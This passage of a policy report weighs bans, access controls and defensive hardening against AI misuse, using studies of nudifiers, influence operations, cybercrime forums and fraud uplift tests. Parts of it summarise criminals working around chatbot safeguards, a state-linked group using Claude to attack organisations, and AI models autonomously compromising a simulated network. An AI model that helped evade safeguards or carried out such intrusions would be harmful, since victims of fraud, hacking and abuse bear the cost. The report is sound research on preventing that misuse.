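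Meta has had similar trouble keeping out advertisers. It blocks searches for words such as "nudify" and has sued one company for advertising a nudifier, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*. But Indicator counted at least 9,156 ads for 11 such tools on Facebook and Instagram within a few months of September 2025, and more than 25,000 over the year. In December 2026, Mantzarlis still found Meta running ads for the platform behind one of the sites.

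AI companies publish more about the accounts they close over propaganda and hacking. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators set up a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. The centre's local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. Some of the operators' claims spread so widely that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles into about a dozen outlets. The operators' AI-written social media comments attracted little attention.

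Closing these accounts took away only a writing tool. The Russian campaign still had its front organization and its contacts, and another chatbot or a person can write a forged memo, so a substitute would probably be about as harmful as ChatGPT. The Iranian comments had done little harm even with ChatGPT, so the harm from a substitute hardly matters there. Exposing the campaigns may do more good than closing the accounts. An outlet that learns that one of its contributors does not exist can remove that contributor's articles and check its other contributors, whichever tool wrote the text.

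At least one campaign has clearly returned after a ban. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts linked to Stop News, a Russian operation it had already disrupted in 2024. The operators were back on ChatGPT, this time using it to write instructions for video generators, apparently those of other companies. An account ban therefore does not always stop a well-organized group, but this case cannot show how many groups give up, since OpenAI would have nothing to report about them.

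In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic closed the group's accounts as it found them, over about ten days, and warned the victims. This ended Claude's part in the campaign, but Anthropic can't see whether the hackers switched to a competitor's service or to an open-weight model running on their own machines.

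A company's figures will tend to make its bans look more successful than they are. Suppose a provider closes 100 accounts. Forty of the owners return under new names, 30 move to other services and 30 give up. If the provider recognizes one in four of those who return, it will detect ten and may conclude that the other 90 are gone for good, when only 30 have stopped. Providers could narrow this gap by sharing technical details of banned accounts, so that each could check whether the same people had opened accounts with it. They would still miss people who had switched to running a model on their own computers.

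Account closures probably vary more in their effect across the four kinds of actor than criminal penalties do. A pupil who is refused by a chatbot and then banned may be embarrassed enough to stop, or may look for a nudifier with no safeguards and do more harm than before. A fraud crew loses the time it takes to open another account. State-backed groups treat closures as a routine part of their work. A committed attacker's account matters mainly as evidence for the police.

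### A test of the EU ban

The EU ban is only days old, so researchers can still decide in advance how to judge it. The comparison should begin before July 2026, when the final text became law, because suppliers had until December to adapt and some may have acted early. It should also allow for growth in traffic. Ten of the top nudifier sites received a little over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier, and a year later the ten most-visited received more than 38 million. The two lists may contain different sites, but if traffic really more than tripled in a year, the total could be higher than before even if the ban prevented a good deal of misuse.

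Five series would cover most of what the displacement argument predicts:

- monthly visits, by country, to a fixed list of nudifier sites, and separately to sites that appear later
- the number of sites that a tester can reach from each member state and that accept photographs of consenting volunteers
- use of the likely substitutes, including Telegram bots, general image services and downloads of open models that someone has altered to undress people
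- anonymous surveys that ask pupils whether anyone has faked a sexual image of them in the past six months
- repeats of the search for politicians' names on the same 200 sites, counting only images that are new

Researchers should collect each series inside the EU and in several countries whose rules stay the same, so that they can tell the three possible outcomes apart. The United Kingdom would make a poor control because it plans its own ban on suppliers.

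| Series | Misuse falls | Misuse moves | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU visits to the listed sites | Fall below the trend elsewhere | Fall below the trend elsewhere | Follow the trend elsewhere |
| EU use of new sites, bots and open models | Follows the trend elsewhere | Rises above it | Follows it |
| Pupils who say someone faked an image of them | Fewer than expected | About as many as expected | About as many as expected |

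The figure in the first row, which newspapers are most likely to quote, doesn't show whether the ban succeeded or only displaced visits. Suppose that visits from outside the EU grow by 20 percent over 18 months. At the same rate, EU visits would have risen from 6.3 million a month to about 7.6 million without the ban. If the actual number is 4 million, the listed sites have lost about 3.6 million visits a month. If EU visits to sites and bots outside the list are 1.8 million a month above the trend, half of the lost traffic has moved, which gives a displacement quotient of −0.5.

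Visits are only an indirect measure of victims, and they miss users who install an open model at home, so the survey of pupils matters most. It also avoids the problem in Korea, because an anonymous answer does not depend on whether the victim trusts the police. However, the survey would have to be large. If 2 percent of pupils had such an experience in a normal half-year and the ban cut this to 1 percent, researchers would need about 5,400 pupils in each of four surveys (before and after the ban, inside and outside the EU) to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a smaller effect would require far more pupils.

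The comparison could overstate the ban's effect because EU users who hide their location with a virtual private network will appear as visitors from elsewhere, which lowers the EU figure and raises the control figure. It could also understate the effect if a seller shuts down worldwide because of the EU fine, since visits would then fall in the control countries too. Comparing member states would help measure the effect of blocking sites, for example if Germany orders internet providers to block a site and Austria does not.

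Results from the first months of a ban would mostly cover a period before anyone enforced it, so researchers should record the date of each fine, blocking order and closure and measure from those dates. Booter attacks recovered within six weeks of the large seizures in 2022, while methamphetamine producers needed about 18 months to replace a lost ingredient. Measuring six months after serious enforcement begins and again after two years would catch both a quick return and a slow one.

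After June 2027, a fall in sexual deepfakes could come from either the supplier ban or the directive that obliges member states to punish sharing. Until then, the supplier ban is the main change in most member states, so the first half of 2027 is the best chance to see its separate effect, if the authorities are enforcing it by then. Afterwards, researchers can still compare countries that made sharing a crime at different times, as they did with American gun laws.

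## Controlling access to AI capabilities

A ban on dangerous uses of AI does little to stop people who do not fear the penalty and can still get the tool. Access controls do not depend on fear of punishment, so they can hold back even a hacking unit whose members will never face trial. They can still displace malicious actors, however, because someone who cannot get one AI model may find another that works nearly as well.

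### What each control withholds

Most AI companies run their best models on their own computers, and customers send requests over the internet. The company usually trains these hosted models to refuse certain requests and adds filters that check the request, the answer or both. These safeguards withhold the same answers from every customer, because a filter knows little about who is asking. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a question about the best ways to hack a network could come from a criminal or from a security professional looking for weaknesses to repair.

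Identity checks let developers withhold a whole model, or its riskier functions, from particular people. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers check their customers against lists of known scammers, possible terrorists and organisations under US trade restrictions. For models that design drugs, they also propose a filter that hides very toxic compounds from ordinary users, while researchers who study countermeasures could apply for access. Checks make the most sense for the most capable models, since a company can leave its weaker ones open to everyone.

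A developer can also decide not to release a model's files, which keeps anyone outside the company from running or altering the model unsupervised. Safeguards and identity checks depend on this decision. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, explains that a developer that releases the files permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve the safeguards, choose the users or withdraw the model.

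Some developers only postpone releasing a model's files. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back the files of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. By mid-October the research group Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model in cybersecurity.

| Control | What it withholds | From whom | Who can do without it |
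|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in a hosted model | Certain answers | Every customer | People with another model that gives the answer |
| Identity checks | The strongest models or their riskier functions | People who appear on a list or cannot show who they are | People with a convincing false identity |
| Keeping the files private | Unsupervised use and alteration | Everyone outside the company | States and companies that can train a similar model |

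### What forum users ran into

The best evidence on how safeguards affect small-time offenders comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a Cambridge-led study. Collier also led the study of booter closures. The team searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels and kept 97,895 threads that matched AI-related words and began between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 10 December 2025. They later extended the sample to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads. Two researchers read about 3,200 threads from the original sample closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

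The sample size overstates how much criminals talk about AI, because the search matched any thread containing a word such as "model" or "prompt". None of the eleven AI topics the team tracked up to December 2025 drew more than 100 threads in a month.

Early on, forum members readily shared ways to get around the safeguards of commercial chatbots. From late 2024 they grew frustrated because new methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Members still discussed such methods often in 2026, but the methods had become more elaborate. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the companies' countermeasures were fairly successful.

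Many members turned to open-weight models, which no company can update after release. They found them slower, demanding to run and much less useful. The second and third premises of the displacement argument held for these members, because they looked for a substitute and found one, but the fourth did not, because the substitute was poor.

Safeguards also created a small trade in images that ordinary services refuse to make. In spring 2023, one seller offered to turn pictures of women into nudes for $1 each or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices over time, because customers pay only if they can't easily get the picture elsewhere. The price was already low, and it seems to have fallen. When Mantzarlis tested ten nudifier sites in December 2026, six showed a nude result for free. The quality may differ, and nobody knows how many customers paid the 2023 price, but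 the comparison suggests that refusals by ordinary services now protect victims less than they did.

It is harder to tell whether safeguards explain why criminals have gained so little from AI. Hughes and colleagues found that novices gained little from AI coding tools, even those without safeguards, and preferred ready-made scripts. Several sellers advertised chatbots built for crime, but hardly any buyers reported success, and the people behind one product admitted that it was only an unrestricted version of ChatGPT that anyone could match. If an unrestricted chatbot does not enable a novice to write malware, refusals cannot be what holds the novice back. Safeguards should matter more where the model does the whole job, such as faking an image.

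*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) examines 163 threads posted on 21 forums between January and July 2025. Some of these forums admit members only by invitation or after vetting, so the study covers more experienced offenders. They also liked open-weight models for having fewer restrictions and for running without outside monitoring, but thought them weaker than ChatGPT or Claude. The threads mentioned 27 AI products made for crime, but only six came up more than twice, and experienced members dismissed several as scams.

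Dupont and colleagues also found that members feared surveillance. Members assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic help the police, and warned each other to keep identifying details out of their requests. This is at most weak deterrence, since they were urging each other to be careful rather than to stop.

The two studies disagree about how inventively criminals use AI. Hughes and colleagues saw interest in criminal chatbots fall from early 2024 and found no distinctly new kinds of crime. Dupont and colleagues describe an emerging market and new uses in fraud, such as automated telephone calls to victims, although they place criminal AI overall at the stage of "experimental curiosity". The difference is probably due in part to how each team chose its threads. Dupont and colleagues picked 163 relevant threads out of 12,707, which shows what the keenest users were trying, while Hughes and colleagues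 relied heavily on random samples, which show what ordinary members do. Hughes and colleagues also used a language model to pick out threads about AI coding, and found that those threads alone would have given a wholly misleading picture.

Neither study covers organised crime groups or state hackers, who have no need to post on forums. Anyone with a working method also has good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that someone would be selling such a method by now, as happened with earlier criminal tools. That is a reasonable argument about small-time offenders, but it does not apply to a state-backed group like the one that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations in 2025, which had nothing to sell.

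### Measured uplift

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, AISI researchers Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure part of the uplift that AI gives fraudsters over a web search. They worked with police and policy experts on three crimes: romance scams, identity theft, and scams in which the fraudster impersonates a company's chief executive. For each crime, they wrote series of twelve questions that ran from planning to reaching more victims. They put many variations of these to 14 models, 20,088 tests in all, and ran each test five times.

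Another AI model graded the answers from 1 to 6 on two scales. The first measured how usable the answer was, where 1 is a refusal, 2 is generic information, 3 is a draft that still needs work and 4 is material ready for use. Of the answers, 88.5 percent scored 1 or 2, and 5.6 percent scored 4 or more. The second scale compared the answer with what experts thought a web search would provide. About two thirds of the answers were no better than a search. Most of the rest saved time by organising the information, and 7.5 percent gave detailed guidance or more.

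The choice of model had the largest effect on how usable the answers were. Two of the 14 models were open-weight and had been retrained to stop refusing requests, and 22.5 percent of their answers were ready for use, four times the overall rate. One of the two, a small version of Meta's Llama, scored highest, ahead of far more capable commercial models.

This result suggests that a fraudster who loses a commercial account and moves to the small Llama model may get more help than before, which would put the relative harm above one. However, forum users complained that open-weight models were poor. The findings may differ because they concern different tasks. Much of the forum discussion was about code, which has to work, while a false dating profile only has to sound plausible. For the profile, a weak model that never refuses can be more useful than a stronger one that may refuse.

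The tests probably understate what AI can do for fraudsters today. The models date from 2024 and 2025, the testers made only simple attempts to get past the safeguards, and the tests covered only text, although much AI fraud relies on cloned voices and faked video. Mai and colleagues also did not have people do the same tasks with a search engine, so the comparison with a web search rests on expert judgement. Even with a usable script, a fraudster still has more to do before a fraud succeeds.

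### The claim that crime rose after ChatGPT

*Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) reaches a much more alarming conclusion. It compares trends in two public databases of reports before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. One database lists internet addresses that users report for malicious activity such as spam or hacking. In the paper's model, the weekly number of reported addresses jumped by 1.12 million, from roughly 4.6 million. The other database collects reports of cryptocurrency scams, which jumped by about 720 a week, from roughly 950, and then grew faster than before.

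In these data, only the timing links the jumps to AI. Luu and Samuel had no comparison group that ChatGPT did not affect, so anything else that changed around the end of 2022 could have caused them. The increase in crypto scams remained after they adjusted for the price of Bitcoin, but both databases count reports, which also rise when more companies and victims learn to report. An immediate jump is also odd, because criminals need time to learn a new tool. Hughes and colleagues saw general excitement on the forums in 2023, and experiments and growing doubts only later.

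*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) distinguishes between whether an AI system can do a harmful task, how well it does it, and whether anyone uses it that way in practice. Mai and colleagues measured how well AI performs. The forum studies examined use through what people say about it. Luu and Samuel measured total malicious activity without observing any use of AI. The findings could therefore all be true, for example if AI helped professional scammers who never post on public forums.

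The findings may also differ because the studies cover different periods. Luu and Samuel's data end in October 2023, about a year before forum users began to complain that their methods no longer lasted. If weak early safeguards let misuse rise and stronger ones later contained it, the same two databases should show growth slowing from late 2024. On the published evidence, the forum studies are the better guide to ordinary offenders, and the size of any effect on professional fraud is unknown.

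### Grok, where the barrier was low

Most evidence on access controls comes from people who encounter them, but a case in early 2026 involved a tool with few restrictions. Hughes and colleagues recount that the image generator of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, was explicitly promoted for producing sexualised content with very few restrictions. Users made sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent, and some critics called for a ban on the whole platform.

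Nudifiers and paid image sellers had existed for years by then. If everyone whom ordinary services refused had gone to a nudifier, dropping the refusals at one service would have changed where people made such images but left the number of images roughly the same. The outcry suggests that the number rose sharply. That can happen even when the substitute is free and just as good. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people would fake a sexual image of someone if it took a single request, but only 50 would look for a special app. A refusal then prevents 95 percent of the offences, and a service that stops refusing multiplies them by twenty. In the first section's formula, *s*, the share of blocked people who search for a substitute, is 0.05 in this example.

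The real share is unknown because no one counted how many of Grok's users had used a nudifier before. Grok also did more than remove a barrier, since it let users make images on a social network where the victim's acquaintances might see them, and the promotion may have persuaded some people that the behaviour was acceptable. Even so, the case is strong evidence that safeguards at mass-market services hold back casual misusers, who are numerous and give up easily.

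Hughes and colleagues think harassment of this kind deserves more urgent attention than AI-assisted hacking. They don't expect safeguards to stop specialists who have the time and skill to adapt models themselves.

### How far behind the substitute is

For people who do keep looking, the main substitute is an open-weight model. Its value to an attacker depends on how far it trails the best closed models, whose weights their developers keep private. Researchers measure this gap in time, so an open-weight model released in June that performs like a closed model released in February is four months behind.

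| Who measured | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025 (models from January to September) | Cybersecurity | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The latest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

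In AISI's tests, the earlier model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on 70 short exercises in skills such as finding flaws in software. On a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. An open-weight model may therefore lag more on a whole attack than on its parts, although AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

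Other testers rank GLM-5.2 differently. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies found it on a par with the leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged its cyber skills similar to those of a closed model from February 2026 and found it significantly less capable than the strongest American models. Tests that developers can study in advance may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 sets of tests and found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

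Price does not deter people from switching to open-weight models. AISI estimates that a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. Refusals were hardly an obstacle either. People limited to a home computer are further behind the best models, because the largest open-weight models need more computing power than a home computer has. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier.

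### What the delay buys

AISI describes the gap as preparation time. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get a comparable model without safeguards. Suppose a new closed model finds 100 serious flaws in widely used software that no earlier model could find, and an open-weight model can do the same six and a half months later. If software makers have repaired 80 by then, attackers with the open-weight model have 20 left to exploit, but if the makers have repaired only ten, the delay has achieved little.

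A repair also protects nobody until people install it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that its researchers had used GLM-5.3 to turn public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Developing each attack cost about 1,000 dollars. Half a year is probably enough for a browser that updates itself, but many hospitals and factories take much longer to replace their software.

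Unlike a drug shortage, which ends when producers find another source, the gap between closed and open-weight models can last as long as closed models keep improving and open-weight ones keep trailing by six or seven months. Attackers without access to closed models stay that far behind. The open-weight models they use become more dangerous in absolute terms as they improve, but the relative harm does not necessarily rise. The delay is over for tasks that stopped getting harder long ago. Open-weight models can already fake nude images, so withholding the next closed model protects no victim of that offence. Closed models still lead in finding new software flaws, so restricting access to them still withholds a useful capability from attackers.

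The gap between closed and open-weight models could also change suddenly. In April 2026, AISI saw two closed models make some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever measured, and it does not claim to know how soon open-weight models will match them.

### Whether a model resembles a drug precursor

Controls on drug precursors worked best when few companies made the chemical and drug producers had no other method. AI is similar in some ways, since only a few developers can train a leading model and everyone else depends on what they supply.

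The comparison with controls on drug-making chemicals no longer holds once a model's files are public. Drug producers use up chemicals with every batch and have to buy more, which gives the authorities repeated chances to intervene. If police seize 90 percent of the supply, producers can make about a tenth as much of the drug. An AI model is not used up when it runs, and anyone with a copy can make more for free. If police somehow deleted 90 percent of the copies, the remaining owners could replace them within a day.

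A single open-weight release anywhere can undo the restrictions other developers place on their models. When American rules made methamphetamine precursors scarce, Mexican producers had to expand, smuggle the drug across a border and charge buyers more. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model released in another country. Controls on model files therefore have to work before release, and they last only until someone publishes a model of similar ability.

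A hosted model is closer to cold medicine kept behind a pharmacy counter. Users have to go back to the supplier for every request, and the supplier can check who they are, keep a record and refuse. Unlike a pharmacist, the AI provider can also see what customers do with the product and withdraw it from everyone at once.

Computer chips also resemble precursors because nobody can copy them for free. Anderljung and Hazell note that sellers of chips and rented computing power already check customers against US trade restrictions, and could also check for others likely to misuse the chips or computing power. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But chips work for years after they are sold, and small models need only modest chips, so these controls can slow the training of large models far more than the misuse of small ones.

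Making chemical weapons requires physical precursors. Researchers used a drug-discovery model on an old laptop to generate 40,000 predicted toxins, but they still had no actual toxin. Anderljung and Hazell note that export controls connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly restrict chemicals, not information about toxicity. They expect controls on ingredients and on companies that make chemicals to order to matter more than controls on the AI. A committed attacker can copy the model but still has to obtain chemicals, which run out.

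### The cost to honest users

Almost every control on misuse also gets in the way of legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they compare the two sides with a formula:

(number of misuses / number of uses) × (harm per misuse / value per use) × (share of misuses caught / share of uses caught by mistake) × (effect on a caught misuse / effect on a caught use)

An access control does more good than harm if the ratio of the harm it prevents to the value honest users lose is above one. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 requests to a chatbot are misuse, and that each misuse does 200 times as much harm as an honest request does good. A filter catches 80 percent of the misuses and 2 percent of the honest requests. The misusers it catches still do half as much harm by other means, and the honest users it catches lose a quarter of the value of their request. The ratio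 is 10/9,990 × 200 × 80/2 × 0.5/0.25, or about 16, so the filter is well worth having.

Displacement changes the effect of catching a misuse, which is the share of harm avoided among people who lose the tool and equals 1 − (1 − *d*) × *h*. If nobody gives up (*d* = 0) and the substitute does 97 percent as much harm (*h* = 0.97), that effect falls from 0.5 to 0.03 and the result drops just below one, meaning the filter burdens honest users more than it helps victims. Good substitutes can therefore make a sensible control a bad one, even if the filter works exactly as before.

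Access controls can also block harmless uses and hinder research. Anderljung and Hazell mention a filter in OpenAI's DALL-E 2 that rejected a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Academics also need access to a model to examine its faults. AISI worries about open-weight models but also lists their advantages: organisations can run them without sending data to anyone, adapt them to their own tasks and rely on them not to change or disappear, and some safety research requires the model weights.

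Anderljung and Hazell reply that some restrictions hardly affect honest users. A blunt restriction on a tool made only to undress people in photographs would block almost no honest use. For general models, they favor more precise controls. A company can judge a customer by a pattern of requests instead of a single one. Without refusing any requests, it can also keep records that help the police trace crimes. They add that controls can benefit honest users too. One study estimated that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not filter email.

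With identity checks, a security professional who proves their occupation once may get answers that a filter would otherwise keep refusing. But the company learns who is asking what, and people who can't document their work are left with the more restricted service.

The dispute is sharpest over models that are good at hacking, because attackers and defenders can use the same skill to find flaws. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If Papadatos is right, keeping a model's files private for six months helps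 the hospital more than it hurts Hugging Face, as long as the hospital uses that time to improve its defenses.

American policy does not yet follow either view. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open-weight ones. Any restrictions resulting from these reviews will affect customers of the closed services, including security professionals, while anyone those services refuse can still download an open-weight model that is about six months behind the closed ones.

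## Raising the cost of the attack

Bans threaten offenders with punishment, and access controls keep a tool from them. Defenders can also make the attack itself fail more often or bring in less money. If a bank holds large transfers to new recipients for a day, a victim has time to notice a fraud, whether the caller used a cloned voice or their own. A fraudster who switches to another AI model faces the same delay.

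Becker's condition, as the section on deterrence gave it, assumes that every offence succeeds. Many attempts fail, so an attacker has to discount the gain by v, the chance that one attempt succeeds. An attack then pays only if

v × G > C + p × S

where C is the cost of one attempt and p the chance that it leads to punishment.

Dividing the right-hand side by v gives the cost of one success, (C + p × S) / v. A defence that stops half the attempts therefore doubles both the attack cost per success, C / v, and the punishment an attacker risks for each success, p × S / v. The fraudster in the earlier example stood to take 1,000 dollars, spent 100 dollars' worth of effort and faced an expected punishment of 600 dollars, which left a profit of 300. If a bank's checks stop half of such frauds, the average takings drop to 500 dollars and the fraudster loses 200 per attempt, even with no change in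 the law or policing. This assumes that a failed attempt is as likely to lead to punishment as a successful one.

### When a scam stops paying

Mass scams show how sensitive the condition is to small changes. Suppose a scam message costs 1 cent to write and send, one in 20,000 succeeds, and each success brings in $500. The table does not account for punishment.

| Situation | Cost per message | Messages that succeed | Return per message | Profit per message |
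|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 cent | 1 in 20,000 | 2.5 cents | 1.5 cents |
| Filters stop 80% of messages | 1 cent | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 cents | −0.5 cents |
| Same filters, and AI cuts the cost | 0.1 cents | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 cents | 0.4 cents |

If each message costs the attacker 1 cent, filters have to stop more than 60 percent of messages to make the scam unprofitable. At 0.1 cents, they have to stop more than 96 percent. A tenfold fall in the attacker's cost therefore cuts the share of messages that filters can miss from 40 percent to 4 percent.

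The filters still protect people after the scam becomes profitable again, because a million messages now reach ten victims instead of 50. But the fraudster could reach 50 again by sending five million messages, which would cost 5,000 dollars, half as much as before. AI may also make each message more convincing, which raises v. Punishment would add little here. A campaign of a million messages earns 4,000 dollars, so a penalty that the fraudster would pay 20,000 dollars to avoid deters only if the chance of punishment for the whole campaign is above 20 percent.

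### Engine immobilisers

The engine immobiliser is one of the best-measured examples of a defence that makes an attack fail. It blocks a car's electrical circuits when the key is not in the ignition, so thieves can no longer start the car by joining wires. The European Union required immobilisers in all new passenger cars from October 1998.

*The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) measured the device's effect using Dutch theft records for 24 car models from 1995 to 2008. Whether a car had an immobilizer depended mainly on its year of manufacture, not its risk of theft, so the study could compare cars of the same model from before and after the change, allowing for their age.

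The estimates in an earlier version of van Ours and Vollaard's *The engine immobiliser* imply that the theft rate of cars with immobilisers was 51 percent below that of cars without. Part of this gap arose because thieves turned to older cars, whose theft rate rose by about 30 percent, though the researchers could not estimate that rise precisely. The net reduction was 37 percent. The paper reported these figures as 72, 26 and 46 percent because it treated changes in a logarithm as percentages, which exaggerates large reductions. The final version, published in 2016, puts the net reduction at 40 percent.

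The device worked best against the least committed thieves. After the same conversion, theft fell by about half in the two cheapest classes of car, by a little over a quarter in the middle classes, and by 15 percent for executive cars, though that last drop could be due to chance. Dutch police investigators told the researchers that cheap cars parked on the street tend to attract joyriders and people who need a lift home after a night out. A professional who wants an expensive car can steal the key or haul the car away on a truck. About ten years after the rule, professional thieves also learned to reprogram a car's electronics to start it without the original key.

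Displacement to older cars was bound to shrink, because owners scrapped more of them every year. Motorcycle theft, the most obvious alternative crime, fell throughout the period. The device cost about 50 euros, and the final estimate was that fitting it to 34 cars prevented one theft, at a cost of about 1,700 euros. Published estimates of what a vehicle theft costs society range from about 5,000 to 12,000 euros.

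### Chip cards

Chips in payment cards were less successful. The chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a criminal who copies the card's data cannot make a working duplicate. But it doesn't protect purchases made online or by phone, where the buyer only gives the card's details.

King (2019) reports in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* that counterfeit card fraud in Britain had fallen to 24.2 million pounds by 2017. Remote fraud, committed without the card present, was 409.4 million, nearly three quarters of all card fraud, and total losses were 55 percent higher than in 2010. King attributes the growth in remote fraud to fraudsters shifting their attention to it and to people buying more online. Card spending also grew, so the share lost to fraud fell only slightly, from 7.4 pounds in every 10,000 to 7.0. In Australia, the share nearly doubled over the same years,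 from 3.8 to 7.5 dollars in every 10,000, and remote purchases accounted for 85 percent of card fraud in 2017.

France shows that a second round of hardening can work. Banks and shops there added an identity check to many online payments, and by 2017 it covered 41 percent of remote payments. Card fraud fell that year to 5.4 euros for every 10,000 spent, the lowest rate since at least 2010.

In the United States, which introduced chip cards only in 2015, remote fraud did not surge. Research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found that remote fraud on debit cards grew more slowly just after the change than just before it. American companies already had fairly good tools against remote fraud by then. Fraudsters also had less reason to switch to it, because American cards kept their magnetic stripe, which is easy to copy, and many purchases needed no PIN. Other figures from the bank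 show that counterfeit debit card fraud on networks such as Visa and Mastercard took $9.00 of every $10,000 in 2015 and $9.10 in 2021, compared with about $0.10 in Australia and France. An evaluator who looked only for displacement would have found little and might have called the American change a success, even though one reason for the result was that counterfeiting cards remained profitable.

Remote fraud has since kept growing in the United States, where its 2023 rate on debit cards was higher than card fraud rates in Australia and Europe (Hayashi 2026, *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*).

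British criminals have adapted to online checks too. The consumer organisation Which? reports that measures such as one-time passcodes deterred card fraudsters only briefly. UK Finance (2026), which represents British banks, counted 3.2 million cases of remote card fraud in 2025, 13 percent more than a year earlier. Losses averaged about 132 pounds per case and totalled 423.5 million pounds, only slightly more than in 2017. Which? suggests that fraudsters may be choosing smaller payments to avoid the banks' attention. Many now trick people into giving up the passcode. Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026) describes a general shift from technical attacks to deceiving people directly, which language models can make cheaper.

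### When hardening moves the crime

An offender with several options will take the one with the highest v × G − C − p × S, and will quit if none is above zero. Suppose a criminal earns 30 pounds an hour from counterfeit cards and could earn 20 from stolen card numbers online. If chips in cards make counterfeiting lose money, the criminal moves online, earns only 10 pounds an hour less and does nearly as much harm as before. If online fraud also lost money, the chips would make the criminal quit.

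Cars and cards differed mostly in how available that next option was. Joyriders who could not start a new car needed an old one, and those became scarcer each year, while the websites accepting card numbers that fraudsters needed became more common.

It also helped that the European rule covered every new car at once. Immobilisers spread more slowly in the United States, so thieves there had easy targets for much longer. Twenty years after the device came on the market, only about a third of American cars had one, compared with almost 90 percent of cars in the Netherlands. Similarly, if one bank delays suspicious transfers, its own customers benefit but fraudsters may call the customers of other banks, whereas if all banks do so, fraudsters have to find another way to get the money out.

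### What AI does to the price of an attack

A defender has to assume that C will keep falling. For hacking, the best recent evidence comes from Zero Energy, a company network simulated by the UK's AI Security Institute. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Eight months earlier, a model got all the way through the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time.

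The institute spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it had no way in left on purpose. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and 168 dollars, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and 429 dollars, so the newer model cut the cost by about 60 percent. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about 50 dollars, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

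These prices hold only under the test's conditions, several of which favoured the attacker:

- The models ran without the safeguards that customers face.
- Automated protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI system watched the network or responded to the attack.
- The institute had switched off one group of Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
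- A configuration error let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the computers that faced the outside.

The network was also small and had no real users. But according to Zorz, the institute thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

The lack of defenders probably matters most. The median run lasted most of a day, and a security team that noticed the intruder in the first few hours could have stopped it. Even so, if a break-in could bring a ransom of 100,000 dollars, attempts that cost 168 dollars each would be profitable if more than about one in 600 succeeded, leaving aside the risk of punishment.

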